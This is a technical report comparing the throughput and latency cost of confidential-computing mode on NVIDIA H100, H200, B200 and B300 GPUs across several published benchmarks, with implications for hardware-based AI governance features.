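# The performance cost of confidential computing and attestation on AI accelerators, and what it implies for always-on governance features

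## What confidential mode encrypts and how its cost is measured

Confidential computing is a family of hardware features that keep data secret from whoever operates the machine that processes it. A processor with these features encrypts data that leaves its package, stops the operator from reading data inside it, and signs reports of what it is running. Cloud customers use it to protect health records, prompts and model weights. Some proposals for governing AI would use the same features to make chips continuously prove where they are or what they run. This would take some computing time, which raises the question of how much work the chips' owners would lose.

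The closest evidence on the overhead of governance features comes from engineers who timed the same AI jobs with confidential mode off and then on. Most of them used NVIDIA chips from the Hopper (H100 and H200) and Blackwell (B200, B300 and RTX Pro 6000) generations. Most of the available measurements are of confidential mode, but its overhead is not that of a governance feature, because it protects nearly every byte that passes between chips, far more than a location check would need.

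In an AI server, the central processor (CPU) runs the operating system and schedules work, while the graphics processors (GPUs), often eight to a server, do the arithmetic. Each GPU has its own fast memory, which on most of these chips is high-bandwidth memory. PCIe connects the CPU to each GPU, and NVLink, NVIDIA's own faster connection, links the GPUs to one another. Cloud operators divide a server into virtual machines, whose contents the host software can normally read. In a confidential virtual machine, the CPU encrypts the machine's memory so that the host cannot read it, using for example Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Combined with a GPU in confidential mode, a confidential virtual machine forms a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area whose contents the operator cannot read or alter. Outsiders can verify this setup through attestation, in which the hardware signs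 a report of its identity, firmware and settings, and a remote party checks the report against reference values.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of the H100 by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, assumes an attacker who controls the host's operating system and may have physical access to the machine, including the PCIe connection. It excludes attackers who cut open the chip package to probe the memory inside and those who switch the machine off.

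### The path of one request

Before any work starts, the NVIDIA driver inside the confidential virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive the keys for the session. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the company's white paper on the feature, place attestation next: programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, may run only after it succeeds. A prompt to a language model then takes this route:

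1. The prompt reaches the confidential virtual machine over an ordinary encrypted network connection. Software there decrypts it into the machine's private memory, which the CPU encrypts with a key that the host does not have.
2. Without confidential mode the GPU would now fetch the prompt straight from the CPU's memory. With the mode on, it has no access to private memory. Code on the CPU therefore encrypts the prompt again, with a session key, and writes the result into a bounce buffer, a staging area that the virtual machine and the GPU share and that the host can also see.
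3. A copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves data, pulls the encrypted prompt across PCIe. It checks that nobody has altered the prompt and decrypts it into a protected region of GPU memory.
4. The CPU sends the commands that start the work. Each kernel launch, a command to run one function on the GPU, must also cross PCIe in protected form.
5. The GPU's cores compute on readable data at their normal speed.
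6. A copy engine encrypts the result and puts it in the bounce buffer. Code in the virtual machine checks and decrypts it, and the answer goes back to the customer.

Steps 2, 3 and 6 use AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. The cipher attaches a tag to each message, which the receiver recomputes, so a changed message fails the check. Both ends also keep a counter that advances with every message, so a valid message fails if an attacker records it and sends it again.

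A language model produces its answer in small pieces called tokens, and steps 4 to 6 repeat for each one. Each repetition moves very little data, but the crossings add up, and in most of the serving results their number matters more than the amount of data.

Gu and colleagues could watch much of this path because NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel drivers. CUDA itself is closed, and they call their account of step 4 a reasoned speculation. Sources differ on which bounce buffer the GPU's data passes through. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, give the Linux kernel's general-purpose bounce buffer as an example of the staging area. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, traced that buffer while a GPU was transferring data and saw it carry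 only disk and network traffic. The GPU's data went through buffers that NVIDIA's driver manages, in pieces of about 517 kilobytes. Their description is probably the better one because their evidence is direct. All four have a commercial interest, since Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which sells AI inference inside trusted execution environments, and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which is in the same business.

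The detour is slow compared with direct access. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured the sustained speed of copies from CPU to GPU on a B300. It fell from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes per second once they switched the mode on. (They work at Phala, which also sells confidential computing.)

### What is encrypted on each generation

In the table, "ciphertext" means that someone who tapped that part of the machine would see encrypted data, and "plaintext" means that they would see readable data.

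| Where the data is | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the confidential virtual machine | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| PCIe, between CPU and GPU | Ciphertext, through the bounce buffer | Ciphertext, through the bounce buffer or, with a compatible CPU and drivers, by TEE-I/O |
| GPU cores | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| GPU memory | Plaintext behind a firewall | Plaintext behind a firewall |
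| NVLink, between GPUs | Plaintext | Ciphertext |
| NVSwitch, the chips that route NVLink traffic | Trusted with plaintext | Outside the trusted area |

TEE-I/O, in which the devices themselves encrypt the PCIe link, is meant to remove the bounce buffer. The August 2025 edition of the white paper still described it as a future alternative, and in 2026 Yin and Wang did not find it in mainline software.

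Hopper does not encrypt NVLink traffic, so all eight GPUs of a server go to a single confidential virtual machine, a mode that NVIDIA calls Protected PCIe. No other customer shares the links, but someone who physically tapped them could read the traffic. Blackwell encrypts the links, and the operator can divide the eight GPUs among several confidential customers in groups of one, two, four or eight. Performance falls partly because of the encryption and partly because the switches can no longer do the arithmetic they used to do on plaintext.

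Sources disagree about whether GPU memory is encrypted, but the better-supported view is that a firewall protects it without encryption. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell's B100 introduced GPU memory encryption, although no cloud provider then offered the chip in confidential mode for testing. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting model weights from theft, instead describes the memory of both Hopper and Blackwell as access-controlled but unencrypted, because the cores read the weights on every pass through the model and encryption would make each access too slow. (The same paper treats NVLink encryption as common to both generations, while NVIDIA limits it to Blackwell.) Yin and Wang agree with *CloakLM* about the memory. NVIDIA's white paper is also consistent with this view, since it describes data arriving in GPU memory and being decrypted before it enters the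 computation. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of encrypted boundaries omits it.

The firewall blocks host software from reaching the GPU's memory and control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the register protection on an H100 by reading the whole 16-megabyte window normally visible to the host, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode off, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a value. With it on, 0.02 percent did, and nearly all the rest returned zero. That leaves 1,042 readable fields. NVIDIA does not document them, so outsiders cannot tell what all of them hold.

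"Ciphertext" in the PCIe row also needs a qualification. The driver encrypts the payload of its commands to the GPU's control processor, but Gu and colleagues found the headers in plaintext in the shared buffer, where a hostile host could follow the driver's activity and perhaps reorder or drop calls. The commands that wipe GPU memory are signed but not encrypted. The researchers reported these findings to NVIDIA. The findings matter little for performance, but they might matter a good deal for a governance feature whose reports have to withstand a hostile owner.

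A firewall checks permissions and does not change the data, so it should barely slow the GPU, and for arithmetic this holds. Yin and Wang ran a large matrix multiplication, the basic operation of neural networks, on a B300 and measured 1,573.7 trillion operations per second with confidential mode off and 1,569.8 trillion with it on, a drop of 0.2 percent. A chain of 96,000 such multiplications, started with a single command, took 7.03 seconds with the mode off and 7.04 with it on. However, reading and writing a gigabyte of GPU memory was 8.8 percent slower with the mode on. Yin and Wang call this drop modest and don't explain it. The figure comes from a single run, so it is hard to know how reliable it is.

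### How engineers measure the speed of a language model

A server answers a request in two phases. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token. Decode generates the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it. After each step, the GPU sends the new token to the CPU in a small copy called token readback, and software on the CPU prepares the next step.

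Serving one request at a time would leave most of the GPU idle, so inference engines (the programs that run models for users, such as vLLM) process many requests in the same step, which is called batching. Concurrency is the number of requests in progress at once. Both matter because part of the slowdown from confidential mode is a fixed delay per step. A step that serves 64 requests contains more arithmetic than a step that serves one, so the fixed delay makes up a smaller share of its total time.

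Users notice two delays. Time to first token is the delay between the request's arrival and the first token, and it consists mostly of prefill. Time per output token, which some studies call inter-token latency, is the average interval between one token and the next. The owner of the chips cares more about throughput, the number of tokens per second that the server generates for all users together.

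Studies report the cost of confidential mode in several forms that look interchangeable and are not. Let T<sub>off</sub> be the throughput with the mode off and T<sub>on</sub> the throughput with it on. Then

- throughput loss L = (T<sub>off</sub> − T<sub>on</sub>) / T<sub>off</sub>
- slowdown factor S = T<sub>off</sub> / T<sub>on</sub>

and, dividing through, L = 1 − 1/S.

L is the share of throughput lost. S is how many times as long the same work takes, and also how many times as many GPUs the owner needs to restore the original output. The gap between L and S − 1 widens as the overhead grows. Asad and Grunseid trained a model on eight B200s and found that each step took 1.13 times as long. They report this as "13%", which is correct for the increase in time, but the throughput loss is 1 − 1/1.13, or 11.5 percent. When they ran a small model on one B200 with an unmodified inference engine,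 they measured S = 1.5. The work took 50 percent longer, throughput fell by 33 percent, and restoring it would take 50 percent more GPUs.

The second case also shows the effect of a fixed delay per step. If a step takes time t and confidential mode adds a fixed delay c, then S = (t + c)/t and L = c/(t + c). Here t was 4.51 milliseconds, with eight requests in the batch, and c was 2.28 milliseconds. If the step had taken 15 milliseconds, as it might with a bigger batch, the same delay would have caused a loss of about 13 percent on the same chip with the same encryption.

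Latency figures convert less reliably to throughput loss. When decoding takes nearly all the running time, the ratio of the new time per output token to the old is roughly the slowdown factor. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, time per output token rose from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds, which would imply a 29 percent loss of throughput, but measured throughput fell by 26 percent. Verma and Drean report a larger mismatch for a single user on eight GPUs. The interval between tokens rose by 118 percent, which alone would leave 46 percent of the throughput, but their table gives 52 percent.

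Higher latency does not always reduce throughput. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) compares performance with confidential mode on and off while requests arrive at a fixed rate. Confidential mode raised time to first token by 21.8 percent for Mistral-7B, a small model, and by 27.8 percent for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. But a server that still keeps up with arriving requests completes as many per hour as before, so its throughput loss may be close to zero. Yin and Wang's B300 lost 1.1 percent of its throughput with requests arriving at 1.19 per second, while the same kind of chip lost 13 percent running a different model under heavier load. At the lower arrival rate, the chip had enough idle time to hide the slowdown.

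The rest of this report gives overhead as throughput loss where the published data allow the conversion, and as latency where they do not. The headline claim in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* is 98 percent of normal performance with confidential mode on, which is a loss of 2 percent.

### Same machine, mode off and on

The sound way to isolate the performance overhead is a paired comparison. Asad and Grunseid describe theirs in the most detail. Both runs use the same server, GPUs and system disk, and a data disk with identical model files. They differ only in a setting on each GPU and in whether the virtual machine is launched as a confidential one. Verma and Drean did much the same. The comparison therefore measures the combined overhead of both changes, including the CPU's encryption of its own memory, and cannot isolate the overhead of the GPU setting.

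Reported overhead also depends on a study's baseline. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on a system for confidential AI, reports no performance overhead for inference compared with a confidential virtual machine whose GPU is already in confidential mode. This means the system adds no further overhead to that setup. The paper also includes an ordinary virtual machine with the GPU's confidential mode off, and only the comparison with that baseline measures the overhead of confidentiality.

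Paired comparisons are still noisy. Asad and Grunseid found that a GPU in confidential mode can stay in a bad state after earlier jobs, so they restarted the machine between runs. An early test without restarts showed a 16 percent performance loss on a workload whose true loss was 2 percent. Their single runs varied by about 2 percentage points either way, which is why the confidential machine came out faster in a few of their results. For their main result they ran each mode five times, in two separate sessions, and got losses of 3.6 and 2.8 percent. Verma and Drean mostly ran each inference setting once per mode. Yin and Wang's main figures on the B300 also come from single runs, on hardware they have since had to return, and they ask readers to rely on them only for large effects. A 25 percent gap is too large for this sort of error to explain, but telling a 2 percent loss from a 3 percent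 loss requires repeated runs.

Yin and Wang report three different performance losses for serving Qwen3.6-27B on a B300. They found a loss of 13 percent in a test covering the whole benchmark, including the start-up period, and 26 percent in another covering only the steady state after warm-up. A third pair of runs gave 21 percent.

Results are harder to compare across papers. Verma and Drean's shortest workload on one B300, with eight requests in progress, lost 22 percent of its performance in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid's test on one B200, also with eight requests, lost 33 percent. Both used vLLM version 0.22 without changes for confidential mode. But Verma and Drean ran a model with 31 billion parameters, and Asad and Grunseid ran one with 9 billion. A smaller model has shorter steps, so a fixed overhead takes up a larger share of each one. The chips also differ, and perhaps the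 prompts, so these results don't show that the B200 loses more than the B300 would under the same conditions. Dividing the 11-point difference among these causes would require running the missing combinations of chip, model and prompts.

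## The first figures, from the H100 in 2023 and 2024, and their later re-measurement

Researchers were estimating this overhead before any GPU had a confidential mode. In *Graviton*, Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018) designed a trusted execution environment for GPUs that left the cores and memory unchanged. They reasoned that an attacker can hardly tap memory in the same package as the cores, so only the traffic to and from the host needs encryption. They changed the parts of the chip that face the host, mainly the command processor, which receives work from the CPU.

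No chip had these features, so they were emulated in software on an NVIDIA GTX Titan Black. The overhead was 17 percent for a small image classifier, 26 percent for an option-pricing program and 33 percent for a network trained on handwritten digits. These figures seem to be increases in running time, which would mean throughput fell by 15 to 25 percent.

The classifier ran many short kernels, and each protected launch took 9.2 microseconds. In the emulation, authenticating its commands accounted for 77 percent of the training overhead. The option-pricing program launched one long kernel per batch, so command authentication hardly affected it. Volos and colleagues estimated that a hardware engine would cut the time to decrypt a command from 3 microseconds to about 0.03, and the 17 percent figure assumes that the chip has one. Copying 64 megabytes of data took 177 milliseconds instead of 11,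 largely because the CPU had no instructions to speed up the hash function they used and the GPU had none for AES.

*Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) addresses a leak that encryption leaves open. In the paper's test, an operator who saw only when kernels started and finished could tell which of two classes an image belonged to with 78 percent accuracy. Telekine therefore moves the application to the user's own computer and sends commands and data to the remote GPU at a fixed rate and in fixed sizes, with dummy commands to fill the gaps. Training three image models this way took 10 to 22 percent longer than on a local, unprotected GPU. Encryption accounted for 1 to 5 percentage points of that, and the network and the fixed schedule accounted for the rest, so the total overstates the slowdown from encryption alone.

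Telekine's overhead fell as the amount of work between crossings grew. A kernel that ran for 0.14 seconds took nearly eight times as long under the full system, while one that ran for 4.4 seconds took 22 percent longer. With one of the models, classification was 13.7 times slower for one image at a time and 1.21 times slower for 256 at a time.

### NVIDIA's design and its claim

NVIDIA opened early access to confidential computing on the H100 in July 2023, the same month that Nertney (2023) published the first white paper on it, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*. NVIDIA made the mode generally available with CUDA 12.4, for one GPU per virtual machine.

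The H100's design relies on the same assumption as Graviton, but the H100 decrypts data with its copy engines. Graviton used ordinary GPU programs, and decryption took 88 of the 177 milliseconds in the copy above.

NVIDIA told developers in its slides *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood* that CUDA applications could run unchanged and that the GPU would process data in its own memory at full speed. The second claim has held up for arithmetic, where Yin and Wang measured a 0.2 percent difference on a B300. But it covers only the time when the GPU is computing, so customers could still lose throughput to the waits between steps.

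### Phala's benchmark of the H100 and H200

In *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured whole requests to language models. Three of the five authors work at Phala, which sells confidential computing, and a fourth works at io.net, which helped fund the study. They ran vLLM 0.5.4 on one H100 and one H200, with conversations sampled from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Phi-3 with 14 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. They compressed the last of these to 4 bits per parameter to fit it on one GPU.

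They measured tokens per second with one request at a time, then requests per second with vLLM choosing the batch size to maximize use of the chip. They calculated overhead as a percentage of the figure with confidential computing mode off, so their percentages are throughput losses in the sense used here.

| GPU | Model | Throughput loss, one request at a time | Throughput loss, full batches | Rise in time to first token |
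|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8 billion | 6.8% | 3.2% | 19.0% |
| H100 | 14 billion | 4.6% | 2.3% | 18.0% |
| H100 | 70 billion | −0.1% | −0.4% | −0.4% |
| H200 | 8 billion | 8.8% | 7.5% | 21.0% |
| H200 | 14 billion | 6.2% | 7.4% | 25.6% |
| H200 | 70 billion | 2.3% | 0.6% | 3.8% |

The negative values are noise, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to limited precision. They don't report repeated runs, so differences of a point or less in the table mean little.

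Their explanation is that the GPU's own computation is unaffected and the loss comes from moving data over PCIe. The token rates fit a roughly fixed delay per token. On the H100, the 8-billion model produced a token every 7.6 milliseconds with the mode off and every 8.1 with it on, an addition of about 0.56 milliseconds. For the 14-billion model the addition was 0.69 milliseconds, only a little more, while each token took almost twice as long to compute. The larger model therefore lost a smaller share. (Zhu and colleagues also print a column of inter-token latencies, but its values run to 1.5 seconds and more. These are probably the times for whole answers.)

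Confidential mode added 4.6 milliseconds to the 8-billion-parameter model's time to first token on the H100. The number of crossings over the link is a more likely cause than the amount of data, which is too small to explain the delay. A prompt of 1,500 tokens is about 12 kilobytes even at eight bytes per token, and a link carrying one gigabyte per second moves that in about 12 microseconds. The 2026 studies of Blackwell chips looked for the cause in the individual commands.

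Zhu and colleagues conclude that large models have almost no overhead. Overhead does fall as models grow, but the near-zero figure is largely due to how slowly the 70-billion model ran. It has five times as many parameters as the 14-billion model but produced tokens 28 times more slowly on the H100, one every 403 milliseconds. A delay of 0.7 milliseconds is negligible in a step that long. If the step had taken five times as long as the smaller model's, or about 72 milliseconds, the same delay would have caused a loss of about 1 percent. On the H200, confidential mode added 5.6 milliseconds per token to the 70-billion model, six times what it added to the 14-billion model. A fixed delay does not explain this difference, and the paper contains no other explanation.

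They also conclude that overhead shrinks as requests get longer. They classed requests by total tokens in the prompt and answer, with up to 100 as short, 101 to 500 as medium and 501 to 1,500 as long. On the H100, the loss for the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 7.2 percent for short requests to 6.9 for medium and 6.7 for long ones. On the H200, the loss for the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 5.7 to 6.2 to 6.4 percent. Length hardly mattered in this range, since no model's loss changed by as much as one percentage point between the shortest and longest groups. Even the long requests were short compared with a document or a code base.

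### From 5 percent to 7 percent

Phala's *Confidential Computing on Nvidia H100 GPU* (2024) put the overhead for most typical queries below 5 percent in its September edition and below 7 percent in its October 29 edition. The September edition covers only the H100. The October edition adds the H200, which lost more throughput than the H100 in all six comparisons. This is probably why the figure rose, although the paper doesn't give a reason.

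"Below 7 percent" is a loose summary. Three of the twelve throughput losses in the table exceed it, all on the H200, though the simple average of the twelve is about 4 percent. The body of the paper also gives an average overhead of "less than 9%", which better describes the largest single loss. The H100 already lost more than 5 percent when running the 8-billion model with one request at a time, so a reader who planned around the September figure would have slightly underestimated the loss in that case.

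Confidential mode added about a third more delay on the H200 machine than on the H100 machine, for both the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models. The experiment can't show whether the GPU caused this, because the H100 sat in a machine with a 96-core AMD processor using SEV-SNP, and the H200 in one with a 48-core Intel processor using TDX. With the mode off, both GPUs produced tokens from the 8-billion-parameter model at nearly the same speed (132.4 and 132.8 per second), so the H200's larger slowdown is not explained by a faster GPU taking shorter steps. The gap looks more like a difference between the hosts than between the GPUs, but only a test with the GPUs swapped would settle it.

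### A rented H100 in 2026

In July 2026 three engineers at Anonym, part of Mozilla, published *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They rented one 80-gigabyte H100 from Google Cloud, in a virtual machine with 26 virtual CPUs. They kept a single model loaded in each test, so their results exclude model swapping, which other researchers have found slower on a confidential H100. They turned off Secure Boot, a check on the software that starts the machine, so they do not claim that the setup was fully secure.

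In the first test, requests arrived at a fixed rate, 10 per second for Mistral-7B and 5 per second for Qwen3-30B-A3B. This test produced the rises of 21.8 and 27.8 percent in time to first token, but the server fell far behind the incoming requests. Mistral's average time to first token was 280 seconds with confidential computing off and 341 seconds with it on, both too long for a chatbot.

The rest of the data shows that requests arrived much faster than the server finished them. Multiplying the time from the first token to the last by the speed at which each request received tokens gives about 1,000 tokens per answer for both models. Dividing the server's total token rate by 1,000 gives the number of requests it finished per second. For Mistral, this was about 1.46 with the mode off and 1.24 with it on, while 10 requests arrived per second.

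When requests arrive faster than the server finishes them, a queue builds up. Let λ be the number arriving per second and μ the number finished per second. Each request then waits 1/μ − 1/λ seconds longer than the one before it, and over N requests the average wait is roughly

W = (N/2) × (1/μ − 1/λ)

N cancels in the ratio of the wait with the mode on to the wait with it off. For Mistral, that ratio is (1/1.24 − 1/10) / (1/1.46 − 1/10), or about 1.21. For Qwen3, which finished 0.82 requests per second with the mode on and 0.99 with it off while 5 arrived, it is 1.26. The queue alone should therefore have lengthened the wait by 21 and 26 percent. The measured increases were 21.8 and 27.8 percent, so slower processing of the prompt itself explains almost none of the added wait.

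This matters for comparisons with Zhu and colleagues, who found a 19 percent rise for a model of about the same size on the H100. The two percentages are similar, but one represents an extra 4.6 milliseconds, evidently on an idle machine, and the other an extra minute in a queue. Most of that minute comes from lower throughput, so adding it to the throughput loss would count the same loss twice.

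The throughput figures are more useful. With confidential computing on, Mistral's total rate fell from 1,458.65 to 1,239.26 tokens per second and Qwen3's from 993.80 to 820.31, losses of 15.0 and 17.5 percent. The Mozilla engineers report gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide the difference by the confidential rate. Their percentages equal S − 1, which is the right figure for someone buying hardware. The engineers suggest reserving 15 to 25 percent more capacity as a starting point.

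### Why the larger model filled up sooner

The second test was closed-loop, meaning that a new request started as soon as an earlier one finished, keeping the number in progress constant. Each value in the table is the average number of requests finished per second over three trials.

| Model | Requests in progress | Mode off | Mode on | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.27 | 1.12 | 11.8% |
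| Mistral-7B | 48 | 1.37 | 1.18 | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 64 | 1.42 | 1.26 | 11.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 80 | 1.52 | 1.28 | 15.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 1.54 | 1.32 | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 40 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 16.8% |

Mistral's throughput kept rising slightly up to 100 requests in both modes. Qwen3's saturated earlier with confidential mode on, and stopped rising at 32 requests instead of 40.

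An inference engine keeps working data in GPU memory for each request until its answer is complete, so it can run only a limited number at once and the rest must wait. In the fixed-rate test, dividing the server's total token rate by the rate per request suggests that about 50 requests ran at a time with Mistral and about 20 with Qwen3, however many were waiting. The weights of a 30-billion-parameter model probably fill most of an 80-gigabyte card, which would leave less room for requests, but the paper gives no memory figures.

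Once the engine is full, additional requests only lengthen the queue, and throughput depends on how fast each step runs. Confidential mode slows each step, which lowers Qwen3's maximum throughput from 1.01 to 0.84 requests per second. A server with a lower maximum tends to reach it with fewer concurrent requests. The gap between the points where the two modes reach their maximum may be smaller than it looks, because the engineers took no measurements between 24 and 32 concurrent requests. If throughput had kept growing in proportion to the number of requests beyond 24, confidential mode would have reached its maximum at about 26 and normal mode at about 28.

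Small shifts can have large effects on users near this point. With 32 concurrent Qwen3 requests, the median time to first token was 2.9 seconds with the mode off and 20.8 seconds with it on. (The paper gives this as 725 percent higher, but 7.2 times as long is 625 percent higher.) At 40 requests, when both servers had queues, the difference was only 9.7 percent. For Mistral with 32 and 48 requests, confidential mode had a shorter time to first token, by 19 and 23 percent, although its throughput was lower. On a busy server, this metric mostly reflects the state of the queue.

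In the fixed-rate test, the Mozilla engineers found more overhead in their larger model, while Zhu and colleagues found less in theirs. These results probably don't conflict. Mozilla's larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. With confidential computing off, it delivered 50 tokens per second to each request, against 28.5 for Mistral. Its steps were therefore shorter than Mistral's, and step time predicts the overhead better than parameter count does.

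### Three percent or fifteen

For small models on an H100 at full load, Zhu and colleagues measured a 3.2 percent loss, and the Mozilla engineers measured a 15.0 percent loss. The two setups differ in almost everything except the GPU generation.

| | H100, 2024 | H200, 2024 | H100, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 94 GB | 141 GB | 80 GB |
| Host | 96-core AMD, SEV-SNP | 48-core Intel, TDX | 26 virtual CPUs, Intel TDX |
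| NVIDIA driver line | 550 and 555 | 550 and 555 | 580 |
| Inference engine | vLLM 0.5.4 | vLLM 0.5.4 | Not named |
| Request length | Up to 1,500 tokens in total | Up to 1,500 tokens in total | About 1,000 tokens of output (inferred) |
| Small model | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
| Loss at full load | 3.2% | 7.5% | 15.0% |

Request length is the weakest explanation. The losses varied by less than a percentage point across all the request lengths that Zhu and colleagues tested, including lengths close to what the Mozilla engineers seem to have used. However, Zhu and colleagues tested length with one request at a time, so it could still matter in a full batch.

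Load alone does not explain the gap either, since both figures come from fully loaded servers. Full batches roughly halved the loss on the H100 in 2024, but in 2026 the loss grew from 10.3 to 16.8 percent as the engineers added Qwen3 requests. These opposite responses to load also need an explanation.

Some evidence suggests that the host contributed to the 15 percent loss. In the 2024 study, the Intel machine lost more than twice as much performance as the AMD machine with the same 8-billion-parameter model and full batches. The 2026 machine also used Intel TDX, and it had fewer CPU cores for encryption. But the two machines in the 2024 comparison also had different GPUs, and even if the host caused the whole difference between them, that would explain a loss of only 7.5 percent, half of the 15 percent.

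That leaves the software, which I think is the most likely source of the rest, though the evidence is indirect. The path between CPU and GPU did not change, since NVIDIA's release notes for the 580 driver still list the bounce buffer for single Hopper GPUs. Inference engines changed a lot in those two years. If a newer engine wastes less time between steps, the normal server gets faster and the same encryption delay causes a larger percentage loss. The delay also seems to have grown. In the 2024 tests it was 0.6 to 0.9 milliseconds per token for the two smaller models. In the 2026 fixed-rate test, confidential mode added 2.9 milliseconds to the interval between a request's tokens for Qwen3 and 4.6 for Mistral, but these intervals include pauses while the server processes other people's prompts, so they aren't a clean measure of one step. The losses of 13 to 26 percent that Phala's own researchers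 reported in 2026 are also consistent with a software cause, though they were measured on a different chip, the B300.

All of this about the engine is a guess, because the Mozilla engineers did not name their engine or profile where the time went. They list PCIe transfers, batching, scheduling and memory pressure as things to measure next. Running vLLM 0.5.4 and a current version on the same rented machine, with confidential computing off and on, would test the guess in a day or so.

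For now, the 2024 figures are a fair guide to a lightly loaded H100 running software from that year. For a busy H100 running small models on software from 2025 or later, it is safer to plan for a performance loss of 10 to 17 percent. That range comes from repeated trials in a cloud setup that anyone can rent, while the low 2024 figures came from people who had a reason to want them low.

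## Loading and swapping models, 2025 to 2026

The 10 to 17 percent loss on a busy H100 applies when the server loads one model and keeps it in GPU memory, so that only small copies pass between CPU and GPU. Other workloads move gigabytes, and their speed depends largely on the bandwidth of the encrypted PCIe link. A server that offers several models on one GPU has to load a model whenever users switch to it. If a model is larger than the GPU's memory, the engine keeps some layers in CPU memory and fetches them as needed, which is called offloading. Engines also move the stored state of paused conversations to CPU memory and bring it back later.

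### How fast data crosses

In *PipeLLM*, Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured how fast an H100 system copied 32-megabyte blocks from CPU to GPU with confidential mode off and on. Yin and Wang ran similar tests on an H200 and a B300, and Asad and Grunseid ran them on a B200. The table gives speeds in gigabytes per second.

| GPU | Mode off | Mode on | Share of speed kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 55.3 | 5.8 | 11% |
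| H200 | 55.3 | 10.0 | 18% |
| B200 | 51.6 | 3.5 to 10.2 | 7 to 20% |
| B300 | 55.5 | 11.3 | 20% |

Chip generation seems to matter little, since the H200, the B300 and the RTX Pro 6000 all reached 10 to 12 gigabytes per second in Yin and Wang's tests. The H100 figure is lower, perhaps because of its CPU or its older software. Asad and Grunseid got about 10 gigabytes per second in one test and 3.5 in another and don't explain the difference. Verma and Drean's results on a B300 also varied widely, from 4 to 11 gigabytes per second.

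The type of CPU memory also affects copy speed. Programmers usually put data for the GPU in pinned memory, which the operating system locks in place so that the GPU can fetch it directly. Copies from ordinary memory, called pageable, are normally much slower, but Verma and Drean found the reverse in confidential mode. Pinned copies fell from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11, while pageable copies fell only from 19.2 to 15.0. Their best guess is that NVIDIA has not optimized the pinned path for this mode. NVIDIA's own inference engine, TensorRT-LLM, already replaces some pinned memory with pageable memory when the mode is on.

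Confidential computing also adds a fixed delay to small copies. On the H100, a call to copy 32 bytes took 14.9 microseconds with the mode on and 1.4 with it off. On the B200, 4-kilobyte copies averaged only 0.13 gigabytes per second. Estimates of the delay differ. Asad and Grunseid put cipher setup at 3 to 6 microseconds, while Yin and Wang put a crossing at about 330. Yin and Wang inferred their figure from a profile of an inference engine, without tracing the driver. In their own test, a 32-byte copy from GPU to CPU took only 40 microseconds with the mode on and 17 with it off, so the 330 probably includes other work, such as allocating memory.

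### Streams, contexts and the AES test

A CUDA program puts its commands into streams, which are queues that the GPU can process at the same time. Streams belong to a context, which is the program's session with the GPU. Without confidential mode, programs often spread copies over several streams so that they overlap.

With the mode on, this no longer works. Yin and Wang measured 4.9 to 5.0 gigabytes per second on an RTX Pro 6000 however many streams they used in one context. When they opened more contexts instead, total speed rose from about 5 gigabytes per second with one context to about 35 with 24. Separate processes, each with its own context, had the same effect. On the B300, the best speed with several processes was 34.2 gigabytes per second into the GPU and 40.0 out of it, or 62 and 70 percent of normal. (They measured 11.5 to 11.7 for a single context on the RTX Pro 6000 in another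 test and don't explain why this one gave 5.)

Yin and Wang conclude that all copies in a context share a small pool of secure copy channels and have to wait for one another. Gu and colleagues write that a program requests such a channel to use one of the GPU's copy engines, and the NVIDIA driver supplies the encryption keys. Yin and Wang could not observe the channels directly, but according to NVIDIA's operations guide, which they quote, a system-wide limit on secure copy channels caps the number of contexts.

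The other candidate is the CPU's encryption. Asad and Grunseid found that large copies kept one core about 77 percent busy with encryption, and that a core could encrypt at most 13.9 gigabytes per second. Using 16 threads in one context cut the transfer speed into the GPU from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes per second. They advise spreading the work across GPUs. They tested only one context per GPU, so their result doesn't conflict with the gain from extra contexts.

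Yin and Wang tested whether encryption limits the link by disabling some of the CPU's encryption instructions. When they disabled the basic instructions for AES and for computing the tags, the combined speed in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second, so CPU encryption can limit the link if it is slow enough. Disabling only the newer instructions, which process several blocks at once, reduced the speed by 3.4 percent. They conclude that the channels set the limit and that a faster cipher would hardly help.

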